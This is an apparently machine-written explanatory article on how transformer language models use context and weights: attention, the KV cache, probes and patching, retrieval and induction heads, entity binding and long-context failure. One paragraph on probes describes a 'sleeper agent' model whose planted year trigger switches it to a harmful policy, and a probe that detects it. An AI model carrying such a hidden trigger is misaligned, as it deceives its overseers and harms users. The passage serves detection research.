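# How transformer language models retrieve information from their context and weights, and how far it can be recovered

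## Where does a transformer keep the information it uses?

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and nearly all current large language models are transformers or close relatives of them. The model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece, appends it, and runs the model again. The model uses two stores of information. One is the context window, the text available to the model as it produces the next piece. This includes the user's prompt, any accompanying documents or instructions, and the model's own output so far. The other is the weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next.

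If a prompt is "Ana lives in Lisbon. The city where Ana lives is", the answer is in the context. If it is "The Space Needle is in the city of", the prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the association must come from the weights. Researchers call information stored in the weights parametric knowledge. The two sources are never completely separate, because the weights also determine how the model processes its context.

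### From a prompt to a prediction

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation model, with an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. Most language models today keep only the decoder. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public, though it is small and old by current standards.

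A tokenizer first cuts the Space Needle prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token in a sample of English. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a row of 4,096 numbers in a table. At this point "Needle" has the same vector whether the text is about a tower or a sewing kit.

That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The term comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who described every layer as reading from this stream and adding its result back in. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out a normalization step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as:

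h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so the final vector at any position is a sum of 1,057 terms: the embedding, 1,024 head outputs and 32 MLP outputs. What a layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, freeing up room. The vector at one layer and position is called an activation, or hidden state, and exists only while the model runs.

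Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. From each residual vector a head computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with three matrices of weights. It then takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position so far, which gives a higher score the better the two match. Vaswani and colleagues put the whole operation in one line, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key:

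Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose three tokens score 4, 1 and 1 after the division by √d. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ is about 2.7, the total is about 60.0, and the first token gets 91% of the weight while the other two get 4.5% each. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, adds up the results, passes the sum through one more matrix and adds the output to the residual stream.

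Without the division by √d, the first token in this example would take practically all the weight. With keys of 128 numbers, as in Llama, √d is 11.3, so the raw dot products would be about 45, 11 and 11. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this extreme leave almost no gradient for training. Their decoder also masks later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

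A head therefore outputs a weighted blend of information from the tokens it reads. When one token gets nearly all the weight, the output is close to a copy, as happens in the retrieval heads that copy relevant tokens from the context into the output. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the query and key matrices determine which tokens a head reads from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information it carries over.

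The MLP works on each position by itself. In its original form it computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ expands the vector, σ is a simple nonlinear function (the original one turns negative numbers into zero) and W₂ brings the vector back to its old length. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the division of labor with a landmark: heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one residual stream, and an MLP layer merges them into a single feature for the bridge.

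An MLP can also add information that was not in the prompt. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". There, W₁ detects the pair, and W₂ adds directions that stand for associated facts, such as basketball. Another head carries the result to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. This idealized example assumes one neuron per feature, which real models rarely have. But it shows how a matrix can store a fact, and the Space Needle prompt has the same structure.

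Most of the weights are in the MLP layers. Llama 3 uses a variant with three matrices per MLP, each 4,096 by 14,336. Over 32 layers, that comes to 5.6 billion weights, about 70% of the model.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model outputs "Seattle", that token joins the context, and the next step can read it like any other token.

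### What separates the two stores

Training sets the weights, and nothing a user types afterward changes them. As Beckmann puts it, the fact about Michael Jordan is in the weights whether or not the model is processing anything about him. The context contains text from the user, the company that deploys the model, a search tool, and the model itself, which adds its output token by token. The context lasts only as long as software keeps sending it to the model. When a chatbot recalls last week's conversation, it is usually because a program saved some text and put it back into the context.

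The context and the weights also differ in who can read them. The context is ordinary text, so anyone with the full transcript can search it for a name, though users often do not see the deploying company's instructions. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but most leading companies keep theirs private. Even someone who has the weights cannot look up Seattle in them, because the 8 billion numbers have no index. They have to run the model and either read its output or measure what happens inside it.

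### The KV cache

The model also uses a third store, the KV (key-value) cache, which it computes from the context and the weights. To process each new token, the model uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The causal mask guarantees that these never change once computed, so serving software saves them in the cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, divide inference into two phases. In "prefill", the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. In "decode", it produces one token per step, each time reading the entire cache and adding one entry per layer.

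For each token, the key-value cache takes up 2 (a key and a value) × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number. For Llama 3.1 8B that is 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A token stands for about four characters, so the cache is tens of thousands of times larger than the text. *HHR* (2026), a paper on faster cache lookup, lists the model's maximum context as 131,072 tokens. At that length, the cache for one conversation takes up 16 GiB, about as much as the model's weights at 2 bytes each. It would be four times larger if the 32 query heads did not share 8 sets of keys and values.

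The cache's match in size with the weights is specific to this model. For a model with 70 billion weights, *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives a cache size of 42.9 GB at the same context length, 31% of the size of the weights. Newer designs shrink the cache further. In Qwen3.6-27B, only every fourth layer has full attention, and *Minima-KV* (2026) calculates that the cache takes 64 KiB per token, or 8 GiB at 131,072 tokens. The other layers keep a state of fixed size, so they have no separate entry for each token to look up later.

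Servers used to free the cache as soon as a request ended. Li and colleagues report that many now keep it and reuse it for any request that begins with the same tokens, such as a long set of standing instructions. The match has to start at the first token because every key and value above the lowest layer depends on the tokens before it.

When memory runs short, a server can move the cache to slower storage, which loses no information, or shrink it, which usually loses some. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) reviews two ways of shrinking it. Quantization stores each number in 8, 4 or even 2 bits instead of 16, and simple schemes lose quality quickly below 4 bits. Eviction discards the entries of tokens that look unimportant. One eviction method, SnapKV, keeps about a quarter of the entries and nearly matches the full cache on aggregate benchmarks. But eviction is irreversible,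 and an average score can hide the failures it causes. Singh warns that tasks whose answer could be anywhere in the prompt fail abruptly once too little of the cache remains.

The model can recompute a lost cache if the text is still available. Whether someone could recover the text from the cache alone is a separate question, with consequences for privacy.

### Four ways to look inside

Much of the evidence about either store comes from four tools. Two of them read activations and two interfere with them.

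A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues probed a "sleeper agent", a model with a deliberately planted trigger. The model behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and switched to a harmful policy when it gave 2024. The researchers built the probe by averaging the activations for exchanges in which the assistant says yes to doing something dangerous, then subtracting the average for those in which it says no. The resulting direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt nearly always scored higher than a random ordinary one. The examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior.

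Even a very accurate probe does not establish that the model's own computation relies on the direction the probe found. A flexible enough probe may learn patterns that have little to do with the property. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and measure how much more accurate it is when trained on the real ones.

The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe how Wendler and colleagues used it on multilingual models and found that the middle layers decoded into English-centered concepts even when the task was in another language. Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm that English is an internal pivot for reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong, because their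 own comparison of methods rates this kind of projection as correlational, and an intermediate vector may be in a format that the unembedding matrix does not decode correctly.

Ablation means switching a component off, by setting its output to zero or to an average, and measuring what the model can no longer do. In another study that Zhang and colleagues cite, Tang and colleagues masked selected neurons to identify regions specific to particular languages. "Amnesic probing" combines ablation with probing. Researchers remove from an activation the component along a probe's direction and check whether the model's behavior gets worse. If it does, that is evidence that the model uses the removed information, provided the removal did not damage something else. If nothing changes, the model may have a second route to the same answer.

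Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another run. The Space Needle prompt is the standard example, from work by Meng and colleagues in 2022 that Zhang and colleagues summarize:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" drops sharply.
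3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at one layer and position, and measure how much of the probability returns.

The MLP layers at the landmark's name, fairly early in the model, and the attention layers at the last token, later on, stood out. Patching is the most direct of the four tests because it shows that a particular activation can bring the answer back. It takes a lot of compute because each activation needs a separate run, and the result depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. It also usually leaves part of the behavior unexplained. According to Barez and colleagues, an identified circuit (a set of interacting components) typically explains 60–80% of a behavior's variance.

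### Present, used, recoverable, absent

Probes and the logit lens give evidence that information is present in the activations, meaning that it can be decoded from them. But an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Evidence that the model uses the information comes from ablation and patching, which test whether the output depends on it.

Whether an outsider can recover the information depends on their access to the model. All four tools require access to its internals. Someone who can only send prompts has to infer the information from the replies, and a confidential instruction may shape every reply without the model ever repeating it. They may also conclude that the model stored a string when it only guessed it correctly.

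The absence of information is the hardest thing to show. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions not to draw from a probe's low accuracy, because the probe may have been too simple to find the information. Similarly, a model's refusal to answer or a failed attack rules out only one way of retrieving it. Even deletion can leave traces. When a server evicts a token from the KV cache, that token's keys and values are gone, but the entries already computed for later tokens still contain any information that attention copied from it.

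## How does attention find and copy information from the context?

A model can use a fact in a long document only if some attention head finds the relevant tokens and moves useful information from them to the position where the model is predicting. Researchers understand this process best in the simplest case, where the text repeats itself.

### Induction heads

Suppose a story introduces a "Mrs Novak", and many pages later the text reaches "Mrs" again. The best guess for the next word is "Novak", although little in the weights favors that name over others. If A stands for "Mrs" and B for "Novak", the pattern is A B ... A, and the model should predict B. Two heads in different layers do this together:

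1. At the first B, a head in a lower layer attends to the token just before it and copies A's identity into B's residual stream. This is a previous-token head.
2. When the text reaches A again, a head in a higher layer computes a query that matches keys containing the information "the token before this one was A". B's position has such a key, so this second head, the induction head, gives it most of the weight.
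3. The induction head's value and output matrices carry B to the current position and raise its logit.

The circuit needs two layers because in the lowest layer B's key depends only on B and its position, so it can't show that B came after A. Elhage and colleagues first found induction heads in 2021, in models with two layers of attention and no MLPs. A follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), gave the usual definition. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. The rule works for any A and B, even in a random sequence, where the model can't have learned in training which token follows which.

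Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the 34 transformers they followed through training, the heads formed during the same short, early period in which most of this ability appeared. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted too. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

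Some later work supports the causal part. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers zeroed the output of every induction head while models predicted synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it was contributing. A separate study of how induction heads arise, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), showed that in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

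### The needle test and retrieval heads

Literal induction is not enough to answer most questions about a document, because they don't end with the words that precede the answer. The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023, is closer to ordinary use. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. In a common version, the needle is a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

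Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to find out which heads do the work. While the model writes its answer, they check each head at every step. A head has copied a token if the token with its highest attention weight lies in the needle and is the same token that the model is now writing. The retrieval score of a head h is then

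retrieval score(h) = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set of tokens that h copied. If a needle has ten tokens and the head copies nine, its score is 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths, and called a head a retrieval head if it reached 0.1.

Few heads meet even that low threshold. The abstract puts the share at less than 5%, while the detailed results give 3% to 6%, depending on the model. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied a needle token. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered the scores far less. A model with some of its retrieval heads masked might mention the sandwich but omit the park, and with all of them masked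 it wrote fluent but invented answers, such as a recommendation to visit the Golden Gate Bridge.

Masking hardly affected the model's performance on questions it answered directly from its weights. It hurt performance when the model reasoned step by step, presumably because the model then has to keep retrieving information from the question and its own earlier text.

Those models are from 2023 and early 2024. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the experiment on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them newer, and found that 4% to 9% of heads qualified as retrieval heads. The needle was a random five-character code, so no model could have known it beforehand. In OLMo-2-7B, masking the 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%, while masking 87 random heads left it unchanged.

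Bayram also looked at which part of the query and key a retrieval head uses to find a match. Most current models mark position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position (rotary position embedding, or RoPE). The fast-rotating pairs distinguish neighboring tokens, while the slowest still line up across thousands of tokens. When Bayram zeroed the 32 slowest of 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads, recall fell from 100% to 18%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions only lowered it to 98%, so long-distance matching seems to depend on the slow pairs.

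### Why the criterion changes the set

These results establish that a small group of heads is necessary for the task, but it is much less clear which heads belong to the group. When Bayram used a second, stricter copying score on Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% of the heads identified by either method were identified by both.

Wu's score also has a built-in blind spot, since it counts only literal copying. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, proposed to score a head by how much attention it gives the relevant passages while the model processes the question:

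QRscore(h) = (1/|q|) Σ_{t in q} Σ_{d in D*} A_h(t → d)

Here q is the question, D* the tokens of the relevant passages, and A_h(t → d) the attention weight from question token t to passage token d. The method needs examples with the relevant passages marked, but doesn't need the answers. Seventy questions about long chat histories were enough to identify one set of heads.

In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by the query-focused score were also in the top 32 by Wu's score. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking Wu's 32 did much less damage, even though they were selected using that test. This is probably because Wu's score identifies heads that are active as the model writes the answer, whereas the query-focused score identifies heads that locate the passage beforehand. If those heads fail, there may be nothing to copy.

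Both scores measure where a head attends and ignore what it adds to the residual stream. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, give an example in which the needle connects someone called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the correct answer is "Yuki". One head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower", but its output does nothing for the logit of "Yuki". Another puts only 8% there and raises that logit substantially. Their method, LOCOS, computes for each source token

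φ = u · (α W_O v)

where α is the attention weight, v the token's value vector, W_O the head's output matrix and u the row of the unembedding matrix for the correct answer. A head scores highly if its contributions come mainly from the needle and not from the rest of the text.

On questions that share few or no words with the needle, ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the answers' overlap with the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Ablating the top 50 heads by Wu's score reduced it to 0.292. The model's recall of facts from its weights and its performance on simple arithmetic stayed at their normal levels.

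Heads that pushed toward the answer just as hard as the selected ones, but used information from outside the needle, were dispensable. This weakens the objection that the method is circular because it selects heads that push toward the answer and then finds that removing them hurts the answer. A better reason for caution is that part of the improvement comes from comparing the needle with the haystack, which doesn't require looking at what heads write. A control that kept this comparison but used only attention weights did nearly as well on several of the six models, and better on Gemma-3-27B.

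### Different heads for different tokens

Wu and colleagues found that 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B copied something from the needle in every context they tried, while weaker heads copied only particular phrases. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the same behavior at each output token in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copy at a typical step, but 238 of its 1,024 heads do so at some point.

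The Jaccard similarity between the active heads and the fixed top 20 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.35. With 13 active heads and 20 on the fixed list, that means roughly 9 are in both. So most of the heads active on a given token come from the fixed list, and the rest come from a long tail of heads that are only occasionally active. About 6 of the 13 stay the same from one token to the next.

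Heads that copy only occasionally also matter. Lin and colleagues ran the model once at each step to see which heads were copying, then masked those heads and ran the step again. Accuracy had fallen from 100% to zero by 20 masked heads per step. Masking the same number from the fixed list reduced accuracy less. The comparison somewhat favors the changing set, because it consists of heads already seen attending to the right token at that step. Still, when the active heads were masked, other heads, including some from the fixed list, took over the copying but could not make up for the loss.

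A list of retrieval heads is therefore best understood as an average. It includes the heads that retrieve most often but omits some that are needed for particular tokens. This is a problem for methods that save memory by keeping the full KV cache only for listed heads. Lin and colleagues also found that the model's last hidden state correlates strongly with which heads will retrieve two tokens later, which they describe as planning. The correlation alone does not show that the model uses that information to prepare for later tokens.

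### Can the heads be made to work better?

If these heads are responsible for retrieval, strengthening them should improve results on long inputs. Two groups tried strengthening them in 2026, one with training and one without.

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, had a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads masked, then trained it to prefer the normal answers. On HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.40 to 48.68. The retrieval scores of the heads they had masked also rose, while those of the other heads barely changed.

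The control experiments make this look weaker. Masking random non-retrieval heads to produce the bad answers still raised the score to 47.19, about a third of the gain from masking retrieval heads. In Qwen3-8B, masking retrieval heads added only 0.89 points at that length, and masking heads at random did slightly better. Ma and Okazaki point out that retrieval is less concentrated in Qwen3, so the remaining heads can compensate for the masked ones and the two answers differ less. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm with only four models.

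*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) increases attention to selected context tokens without changing the model's weights. It uses 16 heads chosen by the query-focused score, which the same five researchers had developed. Before the model produces each token, DySCO runs it partway to find which context tokens these heads attend to. It then adds log β to the attention scores of those tokens in every head, which multiplies their attention weight by β before the softmax divides by the total. If β is 3 and only one token is selected, an attention weight of 10% becomes 25%.

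On LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over long documents, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 43.4 to 51.2 at 64,000 tokens. Using 16 random heads instead of the retrieval heads still raised it to 47.0, so almost half the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads. The choice mattered far more when the model had to follow a path through a list of connections, where retrieval heads raised the score from 19 to 33 and random heads raised it only to 20. Selecting the tokens once and reusing them at every step gave 23, which fits the finding that the model needs different tokens at different steps.

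### A few wide heads or many narrow ones

Models differ in how many heads they have and how long each head's query, key and value vectors are. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 all use vectors of 128 numbers. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, tested whether 128 is a good choice by training models from scratch. Their 3-billion-parameter models had 32 heads of 128, 16 heads of 256 or 8 heads of 512 in each full-attention layer. The number of heads times the vector length is always 4,096, so the number of attention weights and the size of the KV cache stay the same.

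Models with wider heads retrieved better. On RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks that are mostly needle searches, the models' average scores after fine-tuning rose with head width from 48.3 to 51.8 to 58.5, across lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens. The models scored about the same on short tasks. The number of retrieval heads hardly changed with width, so they made up a larger share of all heads in the model with wide heads, and each had more capacity.

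In a test with 0.6-billion-parameter models, widening only the queries and keys to 512 gave a mean score of 37.8, compared with 31.3 for the standard width, while widening only the values gave no improvement. This suggests that narrow heads limit a model's ability to find the right token more than its ability to carry that token's content.

When Tokui and colleagues froze the attention matrices during the long-context stage, the models with wide heads still improved by 7.4 points, while those with standard heads did not improve. So the benefit did not come from better training of those matrices on long texts, either. Other parts of the model must have adapted to make better use of the wide heads. The evidence is still thin, because each 3-billion-parameter design was trained only once and the results of the smaller runs varied widely.

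### Keeping track of who is who

When the context describes several things of the same kind, the model has to find the relevant tokens and also track which thing each one describes. For example, if a user writes that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in, a head that searched only for countries would find two. The model has to bind each country to the right person in its activations, because the weights contain nothing about these two people.

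Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach matching labels, or binding IDs. Alice and France get one ID, Bob and Thailand another. Asked about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's ID, finds Thailand, and gets Bangkok from its weights. They found that an ID is a vector the model adds to the representation of the word:

Bob = f(Bob) + b_person(1), Thailand = f(Thailand) + b_country(1)

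Alice and France have the same form with ID 0. To test this, they averaged over many prompts to estimate the difference between ID 0 and ID 1. Adding that difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's swaps the IDs while leaving the countries where they are. If the account is right, the model should now put Alice in Thailand. This is how often LLaMA-30B still gave the original, correct answer:

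| Question about | No change | Countries' IDs swapped | People's IDs swapped | Both swapped | Both changed with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Swapping both sets of IDs restores the correct pairs, as expected, and random vectors do no harm. This evidence is unusually clear, but it comes from a prompt with only two people. Feng and Steinhardt also swapped the positions of the two people's activations, and the answers hardly changed, so the model was evidently using the IDs rather than the words' location in the text.

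With longer lists, the picture gets more complicated. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found three mechanisms at work in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Take a list in which Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. To find out what Ann loves, the model can use

- a positional signal ("the first pair"),
- a lexical signal ("the pair with Ann in it"), or
- a reflexive signal, which points directly at the token "ale".

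The model needs the reflexive signal for questions in the other direction, such as "Who loves tea?" "Tim" comes before "tea", and a position can use only earlier tokens, so nothing at "Tim" can record that Tim loves tea.

To separate the signals, they ran the model on a second list in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and asked what Ann loves. They then patched the activation at the last token into a run on the original list. The model should now answer "jam", the second item in the original list, if it uses position, "ale" if it uses the lexical signal, and "pie" if it uses the reflexive one. With 20 pairs, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where it often pointed to a neighboring pair. The other two signals were more precise and compensated for much of position's weakness there. A formula combining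 all three matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, against 0.44 for position alone.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can keep apart. They gave open models lists of names with assigned tasks, added distracting text and asked for one person's task. Their measure was the list length at which recall drops halfway to chance. In the older Pythia family this was 3 to 6 pairs, whether the model had 410 million or 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 reached 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters and 24, the longest list tested, at 3 billion, but only 16 at 7 billion. These models are small and no longer recent, so the results are probably weak evidence about today's leading systems.

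Models also have to update bindings when the story changes, for instance when Bob moves. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) identified a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that pass on the updated binding and use it when the model is asked a question. The binding information appears in both queries and keys in Gemma, but mainly in keys in Llama.

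A single token can hold information about two people. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes on the period at the end of each sentence. The probes could decode the traits of both the current character and the previous one, from largely separate directions. The model uses the information about the previous character to work out, for example, who came after Alice, through a kind of induction over people instead of tokens. But when asked whether anyone in the story is tall, it relies only on the tokens of the tall character's own description, although a probe can find the same fact on the next character's tokens.

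That limit matters when a sentence forces two bindings onto one word. Bogdan and Lindsey use this example: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model they tried struggled to answer correctly ("drinks") when asked what Bob prepares. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do it, so newer models may have learned a better way to bind, or a way around the problem.

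## Why do models miss information that is in their context?

A model can have working retrieval heads and still overlook a sentence in its prompt. Accuracy on questions about a document tends to fall as the document grows, often well before the text fills the context window. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) credits the name "context rot" to Hong and colleagues, who documented this decline in 18 leading models.

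A longer document gives a model more text to search, and it usually also contains more passages that resemble the right one. The arithmetic of attention suggests that these similar passages interfere with retrieval more than the added length does.

### How rivals dilute attention

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so whatever one token gains, the others lose. If the evidence (the token with the answer) has attention score s* and every other token has a score s_j, the evidence gets the share

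a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(s_j))

Suppose the evidence scores 8 and 30,000 unrelated tokens score −4 each. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(−4) is about 0.018, the unrelated tokens add only 549 to the denominator, and the evidence keeps 84% of the attention. If one competing token also scores 8, the share drops to 46%, and with five it drops to 16%. It would take about 163,000 more unrelated tokens to lower the share as much as the first competing token does.

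A longer context still reduces the evidence's share in this formula. A million filler tokens scoring −4 would leave the evidence with only 14%, even with no rival. Each time the amount of filler doubles, the evidence's score has to rise by about 0.7 to keep its share the same.

### Testing the prediction

Liu tested whether a* predicts failure in five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. The rest of the prompt was either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or more sentences of the same form, each giving a code for a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. Both versions were the same length and had the sentence with the requested code in the same position.

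Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens was 0.96 to 1.00 with neutral text and 0.11 to 0.21 with the competing sentences. Three of the other models were also nearly perfect with neutral text up to 4,000 tokens, but OLMo-2-1B fell to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river another code. Because the list had only 51 nouns, a prompt of 2,048 tokens contained about three of these contradictions on average, and one of 32,768 tokens contained about 50. Among prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 when the prompt happened to contain no contradiction, and 0.25 to 0.52 when it contained at least one. Extra sentences about other nouns had almost no effect on accuracy.

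This makes the contrast at long lengths harder to interpret. A prompt with two codes for the river has no single right answer, and it doesn't indicate which sentence Liu counted as the evidence. In a 2,048-token prompt, one contradiction lowered the log-probability Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the code Liu counted as correct by 1.37 nats, equivalent to cutting its probability to about a quarter. An even split between the two codes would only have halved the probability, but a model that firmly picks one code and is wrong half the time can also lose 1.37 nats. Since every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, Liu has no long-context results for passages that are similar but compatible.

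For each model, Liu picked the eight heads that attend most to the evidence in a short prompt, then measured the share of their attention that the evidence kept in longer prompts (a*). With competing sentences, this share fell from between 51% and 77% to between 17% and 31%. Across 126,473 trials with 512 to 2,048 tokens, log(1/a*) explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until a* fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply, so the evidence can lose a lot of attention before the answers get worse.

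The longest prompts here were only four times as long as the shortest, so length was unlikely to explain much. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, also a fourfold range, attention still explained about a third of the variance in two models, while length explained 2% to 3%. There was little loss to explain among prompts without contradictions, and attention accounted for only 2% to 10% of it.

Liu also measured attention without changing it, so low attention could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The DySCO experiments described earlier changed attention directly, so they come closer to a causal test. All of Liu's retrieval results come from one artificial task and models far smaller than the ones most people use.

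### Does length hurt by itself?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion. They took short problems in math, coding and general knowledge, put the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and inserted filler between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

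Du and colleagues then tried removing the distraction. They first replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. Then they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question, though the hidden tokens still counted toward position. Liu reports that accuracy still dropped by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. Because nothing was left to compete with the evidence, Du and colleagues concluded that length alone hurts accuracy.

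Liu repeated the masking experiment on the same MMLU multiple-choice questions, and two models similarly lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. Liu then masked the neutral filler in the river task. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 0.48 to 0.54 with the filler masked and 0.96 to 0.99 with it visible. Masking the filler hurt accuracy more than leaving it in, so the drop under masking can't be a measure of the effect of length. Liu attributes the drop to the long empty gap that masking creates in the positions, which models never encounter in training.

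This is a strong objection to the masking result, but it doesn't settle the matter for problems that require reasoning. These are Liu's MMLU scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B with different kinds of filler at 4,096 tokens:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank spaces | 36.0% |

Visible neutral text reduced accuracy very little, but Liu didn't test it on MMLU at greater lengths. The blank spaces reduced accuracy much more, but this may be a separate problem from length, since thousands of spaces in a row are not ordinary text. When Du and colleagues put 30,000 spaces into prompts for commercial models, the effects were too uneven to suggest that length generally lowers accuracy. On grade-school math, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and a Gemini model gained 6.2. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on MMLU.

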